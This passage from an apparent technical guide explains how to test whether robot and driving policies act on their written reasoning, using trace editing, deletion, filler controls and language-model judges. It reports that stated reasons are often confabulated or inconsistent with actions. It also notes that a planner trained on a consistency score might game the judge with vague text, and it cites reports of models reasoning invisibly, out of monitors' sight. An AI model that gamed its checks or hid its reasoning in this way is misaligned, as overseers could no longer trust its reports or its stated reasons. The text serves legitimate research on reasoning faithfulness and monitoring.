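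The proof also requires that a part which depends on the text agrees with it, a condition Foutter and colleagues include in their idea of consistency. Suppose a policy turned left whenever it wrote "turn right". Its words would fully determine its action, so it would satisfy both formulas, but the manoeuvre and the trajectory would contradict each other. The result also requires every trace to be consistent, so a policy that follows its text only 95% of the time because of random variation does not meet the standard. An inconsistency is therefore evidence against a strict causal chain in which the words have their ordinary meaning, but it does not show that the text has no influence.

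### Choosing a policy and setting up the cups

To replace a reasoning trace, the tester needs a policy that writes the trace as text and takes it back as input before computing the action. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) chose DeepThinkVLA for this reason in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. Alpamayo takes more work because its action expert reads the KV cache, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced the trace's tokens and then recomputed the cache. For ORION, they replaced the text in each round of questions and answers. A commercial model that returns only finished actions does not allow this test.

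DeepThinkVLA in a simulator would be suitable for the cup task. It writes a new trace before every chunk of ten actions, so the tester has to change "red" to "blue" in every trace. If the tester edited only one, the policy could write about the red cup again in the next.

Answering questions is a separate ability from writing reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues note that prompting alone usually does not get a VLA to produce reasoning, so developers have to train it to. A policy trained only to write traces might respond to "Why did you pick that cup?" with another plan. The tester can check whether the policy can answer questions by asking some with known answers, such as which cup is on the left and which one the arm is holding. If the policy cannot answer these, the tester should test only its traces. Having another language model answer for it would test that model instead.

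The tester also has to run the same moment at least twice, with and without the change. For the cups, this means saving the positions of the arm and the cups, the images, the instruction and the state of any random number generator. Trinh and colleagues ran the same 200 simulated episodes four times, on two graphics processors and two host computers, and got identical results. But a rebuilt software environment gave different results from the original in 3 of 200 episodes, so they did not compare conditions across the two. Alpamayo starts each trajectory from random noise, so Nguyen and colleagues fixed the random numbers when comparing predictions with and without an edit.

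Nobody can return a real arm and two real cups to exactly the same state, so a tester with a physical robot can work in open loop, scoring the actions the policy predicts from saved images without executing them. In closed loop, where the robot executes its actions and they change what it sees next, the tester has to compare rates over many runs.

The image alone should not determine what the robot does. If only one cup is within reach, the text and the action will both involve that cup under any of the three structures. Trinh and colleagues examined how much the scene reveals about the task in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. One group, called Goal, has ten different tasks in the same scene, so the image cannot determine what to do. In another, the task is always to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to use. In a third,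 the instruction specifies which object goes in a basket. The last group has nine scenes, eight of which have only one task each, so the scene usually identifies the task. They ran their main test on the Goal tasks, where corrupting the trace had hurt performance the most.

In the Goal tasks, however, the instruction names the object, so it conflicts with an edited trace. The instruction "Pick up a cup" avoids this because neither it nor the image determines which colour of cup to pick up.

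An open choice also makes the text's influence easier to detect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another. The models gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that belonged with the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 16% to the action from the original decision. But the text had less influence when a model already strongly preferred an action. Testing only with evenly matched cups will probably overstate how much the text matters in ordinary scenes, so the tester should also include a version in which one cup is much closer.

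Whether the cups are evenly matched depends on the policy, so the tester has to measure it. Trinh and colleagues planned to use the number of similar objects in a scene to measure how far the image determines the task. They dropped the idea before analysing it, partly because the count reflected duplicate objects rather than unclear goals.

It is better to run the unedited cup scene 100 times with different random seeds, swapping the cups in half of the runs. If the arm takes the red cup 98 times, the tester can move the blue cup closer. If it always takes the cup on the right, the choice depends on position, as it did with the stockings, and any explanation that mentions colour is doubtful before the test begins.

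The tester should check what the seed changes. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, it changed the starting state of the scene, while the policy always chose its most probable output. Karnik and colleagues found that repeated traces for the same scene were often near-duplicates at the default temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. They had to raise the temperature to get traces that contradicted one another. Raising it gives the tester more variation, but the policy then runs under different settings from those its developers chose.

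Suppose the arm takes the red cup in 60% of runs and the text names the red cup in 60% of runs. If the text and the action each followed from the image separately, with independent random variation, they would concern the same cup in only 52% of runs ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). Agreement in almost every run would suggest that the text influences the action or that an earlier hidden decision influences both. If the arm always took the red cup, agreement would not be evidence of a link, because the text and the action could match in every run without one.

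A pure toss-up causes a different problem. If only the random seed decides between the cups, "because it is closer" is false even on an unswapped trial, and the policy has no good reason to give. The tester can avoid this by moving the red cup nearer in small steps and recording how often the arm takes it. If the rate rises from, say, 20% to 80%, distance affects the choice without fully determining it, and the policy's explanation can be right or wrong about that effect.

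## Comparing what the policy says with what it does

The easiest test is to record what the policy receives, writes and does, without changing anything, and check whether the three agree. This needs no access to the policy's internal states, so it also works on logs from a commercial robot, provided they include the text. In the cup example, if the trace says the red cup was chosen because it was closer, the tester checks whether it was closer and whether the gripper then closed on it.

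These checks are easy in a simulator, which gives the positions of both cups. They are harder for driving, because a trace describes lanes, traffic lights and other cars, while a trajectory is only a list of positions. Researchers have compared the two in different ways, which partly explains why their results differ.

### From a sentence to a checkable claim

The tester starts by checking the text against the scene. Yu and colleagues judged their 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 using the camera video but not the trajectory, so that the car's movement could not affect their view of the text. They called a trace reliable if the images supported every fact it cited, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the cited facts were a plausible reason for that manoeuvre. Fifty traces (33.3%) failed. Of these, 43 cited something the images did not support, such as a car "directly ahead" that was in the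 next lane. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, and six gave facts that were not a plausible reason for the manoeuvre. Six traces failed two of these criteria.

Reliability depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Traces were reliable in 61 of 75 cases for keeping the lane, 40 of 52 for following another car, 16 of 42 for changing lanes, and 3 of 10 for accelerating to overtake. The traces were most accurate about things a camera shows directly, and least accurate when they depended on where a lane led or whether a gap was big enough.

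Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, applied a stricter standard to the older Alpamayo R1. They used a keyword search to compare the objects mentioned in each trace with a list of labelled objects near the car, and penalised omissions as well as inventions. By this measure, 94 of 282 outputs missed a pedestrian. But the rule counted anyone within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, and a one-sentence reason for braking need not mention someone on the pavement behind the car. An omission counts against an explanation only if the omitted thing influenced the action. Finding that out takes an experiment, so at this stage the tester should mark down only false claims.

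Yu and colleagues dropped the unreliable traces before comparing text with movement, because they wanted to use the text as a specification for a safety monitor. A tester looking for confabulation should keep these traces as a separate group. If a trace mentions a car that isn't there and the policy brakes on an empty road, the real scene doesn't explain why the text and the movement agree. Their agreement suggests some link between them, although a misreading of the image could have caused both.

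Next, the tester turns the stated manoeuvre into a test that the trajectory can pass or fail. Mayumu and colleagues used fixed thresholds. A stated stop passed if the car's final speed was below 0.5 metres per second, and a stated turn passed if the path moved more than a metre to the stated side. Such rules are easy to apply and repeatable, but they can fail a trajectory that matches the text. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs about seven seconds to stop. Alpamayo's trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, so it can end while the car is still braking to a stop.

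The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a mismatch. Yu and colleagues called a trajectory inconsistent if it contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or differed from it materially. Staying in the lane when the stated manoeuvre is a lane change is a mismatch, and so is only slowing down when the stated manoeuvre is a complete stop.

Comparing a trace with a trajectory requires a map of the lanes. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the trace said that the car would nudge left because a rubbish bin was sticking into its lane. The car did so, moving from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction the car had initially been facing. Without the map, the trajectory would seem to contradict the trace.

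To get such measurements automatically, Yu and colleagues listed the routes the car could take from its current position, chose the one closest to the trajectory and calculated the car's distance from the centre of that route at each moment. This method can miss a mismatch between text and driving at junctions. If the text is "continue straight" and the car turns right, the closest route also turns right, so the car appears to keep its lane perfectly. The judge then has to detect the mismatch from the change of heading, which Yu and colleagues also supplied.

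### Checking the judge against people

People can compare a hundred pairs of text and trajectory, but larger tests need an automatic judge, usually a language model. Yu and colleagues tried four models as judges on the 100 pairs with reliable traces, first giving them only the trajectory's coordinates and speeds and then adding the lane measurements. They also tried a program that matched phrases in the text to simple motions. Human annotators had found 26 mismatches among these pairs. The results for the program and two of the models show how much the choice of judge matters:

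| Judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Mismatch rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching program | 9 | 13 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no lane data | 22 | 28 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with lane data | 23 | 16 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no lane data | 18 | 15 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane data | 21 | 4 | 25% |

On the same 100 pairs, the reported rate could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. The program came close to the human total only because the 17 mismatches it missed and its 13 false alarms roughly cancelled out. A tester should therefore compare individual verdicts as well as totals. Yu and colleagues used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls with both misses and false alarms:

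$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{found}}{2 \times \text{found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed}}$$

Every model had a higher F1 score with lane data. Scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 without it and from 0.65 to 0.82 with it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored higher with lane data (0.71) than Opus 5.5 did without it (0.61). Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because Yu and colleagues also adapted the scoring instructions and examples to the lane data.

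The judges still made mistakes. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a stated stop because the nearly stationary car was still moving forward at a few centimetres per second. No judge received the distance to the car in front, so they had to assess "keep distance" from the speed of the policy's own car. Some treated mild acceleration as closing the gap. For claims about other road users, the tester should also give the judges measurements of those road users.

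Raw agreement between a judge and people can also be misleading. If 90% of pairs are consistent, two judges who each answer "consistent" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of pairs ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Foutter and colleagues had four people check 100 traces and compared their majority verdicts with those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority 88% of the time on whether the trajectory fitted the justification, with a kappa of 0.74. It agreed 87% of the time on whether the justification followed from the scene, but kappa was only 0.52. The people also disagreed with each other on this second question, with an average kappa of 0.53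 between pairs, so a judge's score on it reflects a standard that people do not share.

Language models are more dependable when they only extract information from text. Nguyen and colleagues used three language models to extract facts from each trace, such as the stated action, and took the majority answer. On 200 samples, these answers agreed with human labels with a kappa above 0.94. It therefore makes sense to use a model to extract the claim and a program to measure the movement, as long as the program has the lane data.

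The human labels need checking as well. In Yu and colleagues' main set, one annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently labelled only ten of them. The two agreed on consistency in all ten, but this is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because two people who disagreed on a quarter of all pairs would still agree on ten out of ten about one time in eighteen. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, a second annotator agreed on 14 of 18.

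### What the comparisons found on Alpamayo

Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories were more often unsafe when they did not match its text. They labelled the safety of each trajectory without regard to the text. Seven of the 26 inconsistent trajectories (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%). Because these numbers are small, the researchers also collected 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable traces from hazardous scenes, and ten of those were inconsistent. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but most of the 26 inconsistent trajectories were safe, and some unsafe trajectories matched their text.

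A single mismatch may also never affect how the car drives, because Alpamayo can replace a bad plan a tenth of a second later. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm only when Qwen3.5-4B, given lane data, flagged two plans in a row. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

Mayumu and colleagues ran Alpamayo R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips, for a total of 300 outputs. They report a mean consistency of 48.3%. The vehicle continued in 37.9% of cases with a stated stop, and the trajectory failed the check in 31% of cases with a stated slowdown, but all stated nudges and statements about keeping the lane passed.

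That perfect score is hard to reconcile with what Manalu and colleagues found for the same model. They took outputs whose text stated a move to the left or right and checked whether the trajectory ended on that side. It did in 59 of 121 cases for R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than chance. For AutoVLA, another driving policy, the side matched in 66 of 74 cases on recordings from the same collection and 187 of 202 on recordings from another.

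R1 can hardly carry out every nudge and still end up on the wrong side half the time, so at least one of the checks must be misleading. Without lane data, Manalu and colleagues would have counted the nudge around the rubbish bin as a contradiction. A bend in the road is more likely to hide a sideways movement of a metre or so than a full turn, so some of the gap between Alpamayo and AutoVLA may come from the kinds of manoeuvre each policy described. The perfect scores in Mayumu and colleagues' study are also suspicious, because a check that never fails may be too easy to pass.

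Mayumu and colleagues' 48.3% is also not comparable with Yu and colleagues' 74%. The 74% is the share of pairs that people judged consistent after removing unreliable traces. The 48.3% is an average over outputs that include unreliable traces, and it is based on keywords and thresholds with no reported check against human judgement. Mayumu and colleagues do not give the formula for this average, and they count only 78 mismatches, far fewer than a mean of 48.3% over 300 outputs would suggest. The model versions and scenes also differed, with recorded clips for R1 and simulated driving for 1.5. The gap between the figures is therefore not evidence that the later version is more consistent.

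Differences in timing can also lower agreement scores. Nguyen and colleagues found that in simulated driving, Alpamayo often slowed down early but kept generating text that prescribed deceleration after the car had almost stopped. Their score counted this as disagreement, although the text and the movement were parts of the same manoeuvre.

### Training a policy to agree with itself

Once a program can score agreement, developers can train a policy to increase it. Foutter and colleagues tried this because they had compared versions of Alpamayo and found that better driving did not reliably bring better reasoning.

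A critic called Pinocchio scores the consistency of five links between image, description, justification, manoeuvre and trajectory. It is a small model trained on labels from Gemini, which marked each link in 40,000 examples as consistent or not. Some examples were ordinary outputs from the planner, while others had a link deliberately broken, for instance by inserting a justification from a different scene. On held-out examples, the critic's accuracy ranged from 78% for the link between description and justification to 94% for the link between justification and manoeuvre, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

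The reward adds up the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities:

$$r = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e(\text{consistent})$$

One broken link can outweigh four good ones. Four links at 99% and one at 1% give a reward of about −4.6, which is worse than the −3.5 for five links at 50%.

Foutter and colleagues used this reward, together with one for accurate trajectories, to train their own planner on American driving data, then tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All five links were consistent in 61.4% of outputs, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded trajectory accuracy alone. The planner's paths were slightly less accurate, with an average distance from the human driver's path of 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. Most of the gain in consistency may not require a critic that checks all five links, since a version whose reward came from an off-the-shelf model that compared its output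 with a reference answer reached 57.5%.

The 61.4% would be stronger evidence if the policy had never trained on the score. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the final outputs, so the planner may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. Gemini was also instructed to pass a justification that was vague and made no specific claim about movement. A planner could therefore raise its score by writing less specific text, without changing how it drives. A tester can check for this by counting the specific claims in traces from before and after training, and having people or an unrelated model judge both sets.

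Alpamayo 1.5 may have the same problem, because NVIDIA's training method also uses a program to score agreement and rewards it. Yu and colleagues reconstructed that check as a phrase-matching program, which found only 9 of their 26 mismatches. If the policy had learned to satisfy NVIDIA's program, most of the mismatches left after training would be ones the program could not detect. That could explain the low count, but the reconstruction may also be worse than the original at detecting mismatches.

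Foutter and colleagues also trained a version with a reward closer to causal dependence. The reward was higher when replacing the model's trace with one for a different manoeuvre made its trajectory less probable. Only 43.9% of the model's outputs were fully consistent, about the same as with the accuracy reward alone. They did not test whether its trajectories depended more on its trace, so it is unclear whether the reward failed or consistency is a poor measure of dependence.

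Their hazard test gives a better idea of what the planner trained with the critic was doing. They used Gemini to paint a single hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, into 66 driving scenes and compared each output with the one for the original scene. The planner's text and trajectory both responded correctly and consistently in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, but that difference is only about two scenes, too few to rank the policies. Scored separately, the planner's trajectory responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its text in 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the trajectory reacted to a hazard that the text did not clearly identify. Foutter and colleagues had trained this planner for faithfulness, but this result is hard to explain if the trajectory depends on the image only through the text.

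Developers can also enforce agreement between plan and action while a robot is running. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a robot-arm policy write a plan and then generate ten action sequences for it. They simulated each sequence and used GPT-4o to compare images of the outcome with the plan. The robot executed the first sequence that passed. On new combinations of familiar tasks, this raised the success rate from 38% to 53% for the policy with the most training data. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and had trouble when one object hid another.

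With this method, the plan affects the robot's actions because GPT-4o uses it to choose among the sequences. This would happen even if the policy did not follow its own text, so a tester has to turn the selection off to find out whether the policy does.

### When one image produces both

Even a perfect agreement score would not show whether a policy's explanation is confabulated, because the policy can derive both the text and the trajectory from the same image. ORION had the highest agreement of the three driving models that Nguyen and colleagues compared, even though the meaning of its text had no causal effect on its trajectory.

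Disturbing the image does not solve this. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each. The text and trajectory both changed in 83.4% of 265 outputs, and they classed these responses as faithful. But degrading the image would also change both if the text and trajectory only shared a common cause. Changing only the random seed also produced a different explanation in 88 of the 100 clips.

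They also describe a perfectly faithful model as one that satisfies

$$I(R; T \mid X) \approx 0,$$

where $R$ is the reasoning, $T$ the trajectory and $X$ the input. This means that anyone who already knows the input learns nothing more about the trajectory by reading the text. A common-cause structure fits that description exactly, if the random variation in the text and in the trajectory is independent. In a causal chain where the text varies from run to run, reading it would help predict the trajectory.

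Running the cup scene many times can reveal that extra information, but the text and action could still match because the policy made a choice before writing the first word. To rule that out, the tester has to keep the image the same and change the text.

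## Removing or shortening the stated reasoning

To test whether a policy uses its reasoning trace, a tester can start by removing the trace. The tester saves the state at one point in a run, lets the policy write its trace and act, then restores that state and makes the policy act without writing anything. If the trace mentions a red cup and the arm reaches for that cup both times, the policy did not need to write about the cup to choose it.

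Policies that write words and movements in a single output usually mark where the action begins. If the tester inserts that marker straight after the instruction, the policy has to output a movement next. Ganai, Luo and colleagues call this "action forcing" in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*. To keep the first part of the trace, the tester inserts the marker partway through it. In Alpamayo, the tester would instead hide the trace's KV cache entries from the action expert and leave the image entries unchanged.

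The tester should compare the movements themselves, because they can change without affecting the success rate. Either cup satisfies "pick up a cup", so a policy that switched cups whenever it lost its trace could still succeed every time. Karnik and colleagues found that DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86% of runs with its own reasoning and in 87% to 91% with altered, meaningless or missing reasoning, but those rates don't show whether its movements stayed the same. The tester also has to compare runs in pairs, with and without the trace, instead of only counting how often the arm takes each cup. An arm that takes the red cup in 60 of 100 runs with its trace and 60 of 100 without it may have switched cups in many individual runs.

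### The early-action measure

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, turned this into a score. They worked with a robot-arm policy that writes its trace in a fixed series of $N$ steps, such as a plan, a subtask and the next movement. They forced it to act after only the first $i$ steps and compared the result with the action it took after the whole trace:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1 = \sum_d |A_{i,d} - A_d|, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, N$$

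Here $A$ is the action after the full trace, and $A_i$ is the action after the first $i$ steps. The score sums the absolute differences between them over $d$, which indexes the numbers that make up an action. Duan and colleagues call this score action faithfulness and interpret a high value as a sign that the action depended on the steps after step $i$.

Suppose the red cup is to the right of the gripper and the blue cup is to the left. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

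| Reasoning the policy has written | Movement to the right (cm) | Movement down (cm) | Gripper (0 open, 1 closed) | $AF_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan: go to a cup and grasp it | −2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Plan, and subtask: go to the red cup | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whole trace | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The score drops from 5 to 0.5 when the policy names the red cup, and the arm changes direction at the same point. If the arm had moved 3 cm to the right in every row, all the scores would be 0 and the trace would have made no difference to this action.

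The sum mixes units, so in the example closing the gripper counts as much as moving one centimetre, although it affects the cup far more. A tester can divide each number by its usual range, or report the gripper separately. The tester also needs to know how much the action varies when the input stays the same. If two runs with the full trace typically differ by 0.5, a score of 0.5 is not evidence that removing or shortening the trace changed the action.

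Duan and colleagues computed the scores over 1,000 steps of simulated LIBERO tasks. The scores were notably low when the policy had written no reasoning, so the image and instruction had already largely determined the action. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy's origin in OpenVLA, which acts without writing reasons. That may explain how the policy could act without written reasoning, but it doesn't make the reasoning any more important to the action.

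The score was also oddly low at this point. If each step of the trace added something to the action, the score should be highest when every step is missing. Half a trace may disrupt the policy more than no trace. The training settings list no examples with the reasoning dropped, so the policy was not trained to act on a trace that stopped early. A high score can therefore come from this disruption as well as from dependence on the reasoning.

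The main purpose of *Fast ECoT* was to speed up the policy. The original wrote its reasoning steps one after another and took about five seconds per action. The faster version generates all the steps and the action at the same time, using the text from the previous moment, so the text it writes at a given moment can affect the next action but not the current one. Its average success on LIBERO was 80.0%, compared with 70.3% for the original. Its early-action scores were about the same as the original's for most steps.

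### Policies that act without their text

Writing the trace takes time, so developers have a practical reason to drop it. Several have trained policies on stated reasoning and then run them without it.

The policy that Chen and colleagues trained with some reasons left out kept its advantage on LIBERO-90 even when they moved the objects or added distracting ones. Across all three versions of the tasks, it succeeded in 76.4% of episodes without writing any reasons. A policy that wrote its reasons succeeded in 76.6%, and a standard policy never trained on reasons succeeded in 67.4%. Each figure comes from 13,500 episodes, so writing the reasons added almost nothing on these tasks.

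On a real robot arm, the same three kinds of policy scored 77.5%, 60.4% and 50.5%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the policy stopped writing out its reasons, and the loss was especially large for some unfamiliar objects. When told to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the arm succeeded in 66.7% of trials with written reasons and 22.2% without. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 has so few tasks, with such repetitive reasons, that a policy can memorise them. The training method also mattered. A policy trained first on reasons alone and then on actions alone reached 69.4% on the real arm without writing any reasons.

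These comparisons involve policies with different training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the text. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a single policy that can act with or without writing a reasoning trace first. A word in the input sets its mode. In "act" mode it outputs a movement directly, in "think" mode it writes a trace first, and in "follow" mode it carries out an instruction that someone else supplies. Training used the three modes in proportions of 25%, 50% and 25%, respectively. A tester can switch off this policy's reasoning without retraining it or giving it an input it has never seen.

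In simulated placing and stacking tasks, the hybrid policy did about equally well in act and think modes. Training on reasons still helped. On LIBERO the policy averaged 93.7%, compared with 92.1% for the same recipe without reasons, and on a real arm it succeeded in 63% of trials, compared with 41% for OpenVLA. The LIBERO advantage disappeared when both policies started from a model already trained on robot data, so reasons may partly make up for a lack of such data.

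Mazzaglia and colleagues then replaced some of the policy's own thoughts with correct ones from the program that solves the simulated tasks, and the policy succeeded more often. It could evidently use text, which deleting the trace alone would not have shown. Its own text had made no visible difference to success, perhaps because it contained nothing the policy couldn't already work out from the image.

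### How reasons can help in training alone

To write that the red cup is to the left of the gripper, a network has to represent where both are. Training on such sentences teaches it to encode useful facts in its internal states. If the part of the network that computes the action uses those states, it benefits from them whether or not the policy writes the sentence.

Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, separated this benefit from the benefit of reading the text. They trained three versions of each policy on the same data. One learned to write reasons, and its action expert could read them. Another learned to write the same reasons, but they hid the current text from the action expert. The last never trained on reasons. The results below are success rates, except for driving, where the simulator gives a score for each scene:

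| Test | No reasons in training | Reasons in training, hidden from the action | Reasons in training, visible to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, with altered scenes | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| Pressing a button a set number of times | 7.7% | 74.3% | 73.3% |

Hiding the text barely reduced performance in any of these tests. On a more specific driving measure, though, the version that could read its reasons did better, driving 1.01 km for each collision or road departure that was its fault, compared with 0.87 km for the other two.

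In the button task, the camera image doesn't show how many presses the robot has already made. The policy keeps a written list of the subtasks so far, and its action expert reads that list even when it cannot read the newest entry. Text from earlier steps therefore guides the action. A tester who deletes only the current trace would wrongly conclude that the words have no effect, so the test has to cover any text the policy carries forward.

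Equal scores show that a policy can perform well without reading its current reasons. A policy trained to read them may still use them, since the two versions may have learned different ways to reach the same result. Testing this requires removing the text from a single trained policy.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a policy could still write reasons while it moves, for example to help people interpret a self-driving car, even if its action expert cannot see them. However, those written reasons could not have influenced the movement they accompany.

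### Lost content, lost computation or an unfamiliar input

If removing the trace changes the action, the cause may be the loss of computation rather than the loss of content. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it acts, whatever the tokens mean. Replacing the trace with filler of equal length, such as a row of dots, controls for this. If the robot arm takes the red cup with either its own trace or filler, but takes the blue cup with no trace, extra computation explains the change better than the trace's content does.

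Language models can benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites earlier work in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. Models can also solve increasingly hard problems without any visible working. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

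Chen and colleagues found no such benefit in a robot policy. They trained versions with 100, 200 or 300 empty "thinking tokens" before each action, about as many as in a normal trace. These versions succeeded in 63.4% to 63.9% of LIBERO-90 episodes, compared with 67.4% for the standard policy, which had no extra tokens. This is good evidence that extra computation does not explain the gains from reasoning in that policy, but it had only about a billion parameters, and larger policies might make better use of empty tokens.

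This control needs more than one kind of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 17 kinds on multiplication problems and found that the benefit varied with the filler, the prompt and the task. Some fillers changed the model's general behavior. Asking the policy to write less doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a prompt that changes the length of the reasoning also changes what the model writes (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026).

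A policy that has always written a trace may also act badly without one because it has never been in that situation. Shortened traces have the same problem. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small robot-arm policy that performed normally with a limit of 96 tokens of reasoning but succeeded less often at 64 and 48, where the limit cut the text off. The missing words may have contained something the policy needed, or the broken-off text may have disrupted its behavior. A tester can reduce this problem by cutting only at the end of a complete step.

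The stronger control is to use a policy whose training included examples without reasons. Ganai and colleagues' policy had trained only on full traces, so they trained it further on examples without reasoning before testing it with its text suppressed. On familiar tasks, it succeeded in 35 of 39 trials, compared with 24 of 39 for a policy that had never trained on reasons. With unfamiliar target objects, it succeeded in 14 of 39, compared with 17 of 39 for the policy that had never trained on reasons. Another policy, trained on reasons selected for how well they predicted the action, succeeded in 29 of 39 trials with unfamiliar objects, also without writing anything. The benefit that remains without text therefore depends on which reasons the policy learned from.

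However, extra training changes the policy, which may learn to rely less on its trace, so the result applies to the retrained version and not to the original. An easier check, which leaves the policy unchanged, is to put a single cup on the table and remove the trace. If the arm fumbles even then, losing the trace has damaged its control in general, and a switch from red to blue in the main test is weak evidence that the words were guiding its choice.

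## Replacing the stated reasoning and watching the action

Replacing a reasoning trace with a different one lets the tester predict how the action should change, whereas deleting it can show only that something changes. If the trace guides the arm's choice, changing "red cup" to "blue cup" should send the arm to the blue cup. Replacement also avoids leaving a gap, which can disrupt a policy whatever the trace contained.

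### Editing one claim

The tester saves and restores the state as in the removal test, but before the policy computes its action, the tester replaces the trace with a copy that has one claim changed. For example, the copy might name the blue cup as the target instead of the red one. The arm has followed the edited trace only if it moves to the blue cup. If it hesitates or knocks over the red cup, the edit only disturbed it.

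Changing only one claim in a trace can be hard. In "take the red cup because it is closer", replacing "red" with "blue" also makes the reason false, so an arm that still takes the red cup may have ignored the text or may have acted on the word "closer". The tester can leave the reason out of both versions and edit the reason in a separate run. The edit also has to cover every mention of the cup, since a trace that names both colours contradicts itself. The replacement should name something in the scene, or no movement would count as following it.

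How to insert the text depends on the policy. Trinh and colleagues let DeepThinkVLA write its trace, which took about 1.5 seconds. They edited the text and put it back between the markers that enclose a trace, and the policy then computed the action chunk from it in about 0.1 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed Alpamayo's cache by feeding in the new words one token at a time, as if the model had written them. Changing the cache entry for a single word would not be enough, because the entries for all later words depend on it.

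### Controls for the insertion and for the words

Reinserting a policy's own reasoning unchanged can still alter its action, because the inserting code may drop a marker or shift the tokens that follow. *CoTinyVLA* reports that removing the reasoning a small robot-arm policy writes before each action chunk cut its success rate to 0%. But the removal also moved the position from which the policy's action component reads, so the failure is poor evidence that the reasoning mattered.

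The self-replacement control catches such faults. The tester turns the policy's own trace into text, puts it back through the editing procedure unchanged, and checks that the action stays the same. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Alpamayo, the trajectories were identical in all 22 open-loop runs. ORION's trajectories differed by less than 2 millimetres at three seconds, probably because of rounding on the graphics processor. In closed loop, small differences can build up. After 5.9 seconds of self-replacement, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 0.6 metres behind its normal position, with a 95% interval from 1.2 metres behind to level. An edit counts as having an effect only if it produces a clearly larger difference than that.

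Inserted text might also affect the action through its length or vocabulary rather than its meaning. In the scrambled-text control, the tester shuffles the words of the replacement before inserting it. If the shuffled version has the same effect as the original, grammar and word order made no difference. The meaning of individual words might still have mattered, since a policy that reacts to the word "pedestrian" would brake for both versions. To rule this out, the tester also needs text unrelated to any manoeuvre and text that calls for the opposite manoeuvre.

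Adding a neutral sentence can show how much any added text disturbs the policy. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, doing this changed a language model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

### ORION follows its images

Nguyen and colleagues first compared the text with the driving without changing anything. Each scene in the driving simulator CARLA contained one important thing, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. They labelled both the stated intention and the commanded speed as accelerate, maintain or decelerate, allowing more than one label for each, and counted any overlap as agreement. They averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light would not dominate the score.

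ORION's actions matched its stated reasoning most often, with agreement of 74% to 100% depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% while approaching a stopped car in its lane. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, ORION's commanded speed agreed with 96.5% of its statements about accelerating and 85.7% of those about slowing down. Both versions of Alpamayo held their speed in that range regardless of what they had written. However, ORION's descriptions were less accurate. With a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of its outputs mentioned things that did not exist, compared with 17% to 21% for the two Alpamayo versions. About one in seven of the 126 ORION outputs the researchers inspected contradicted itself.

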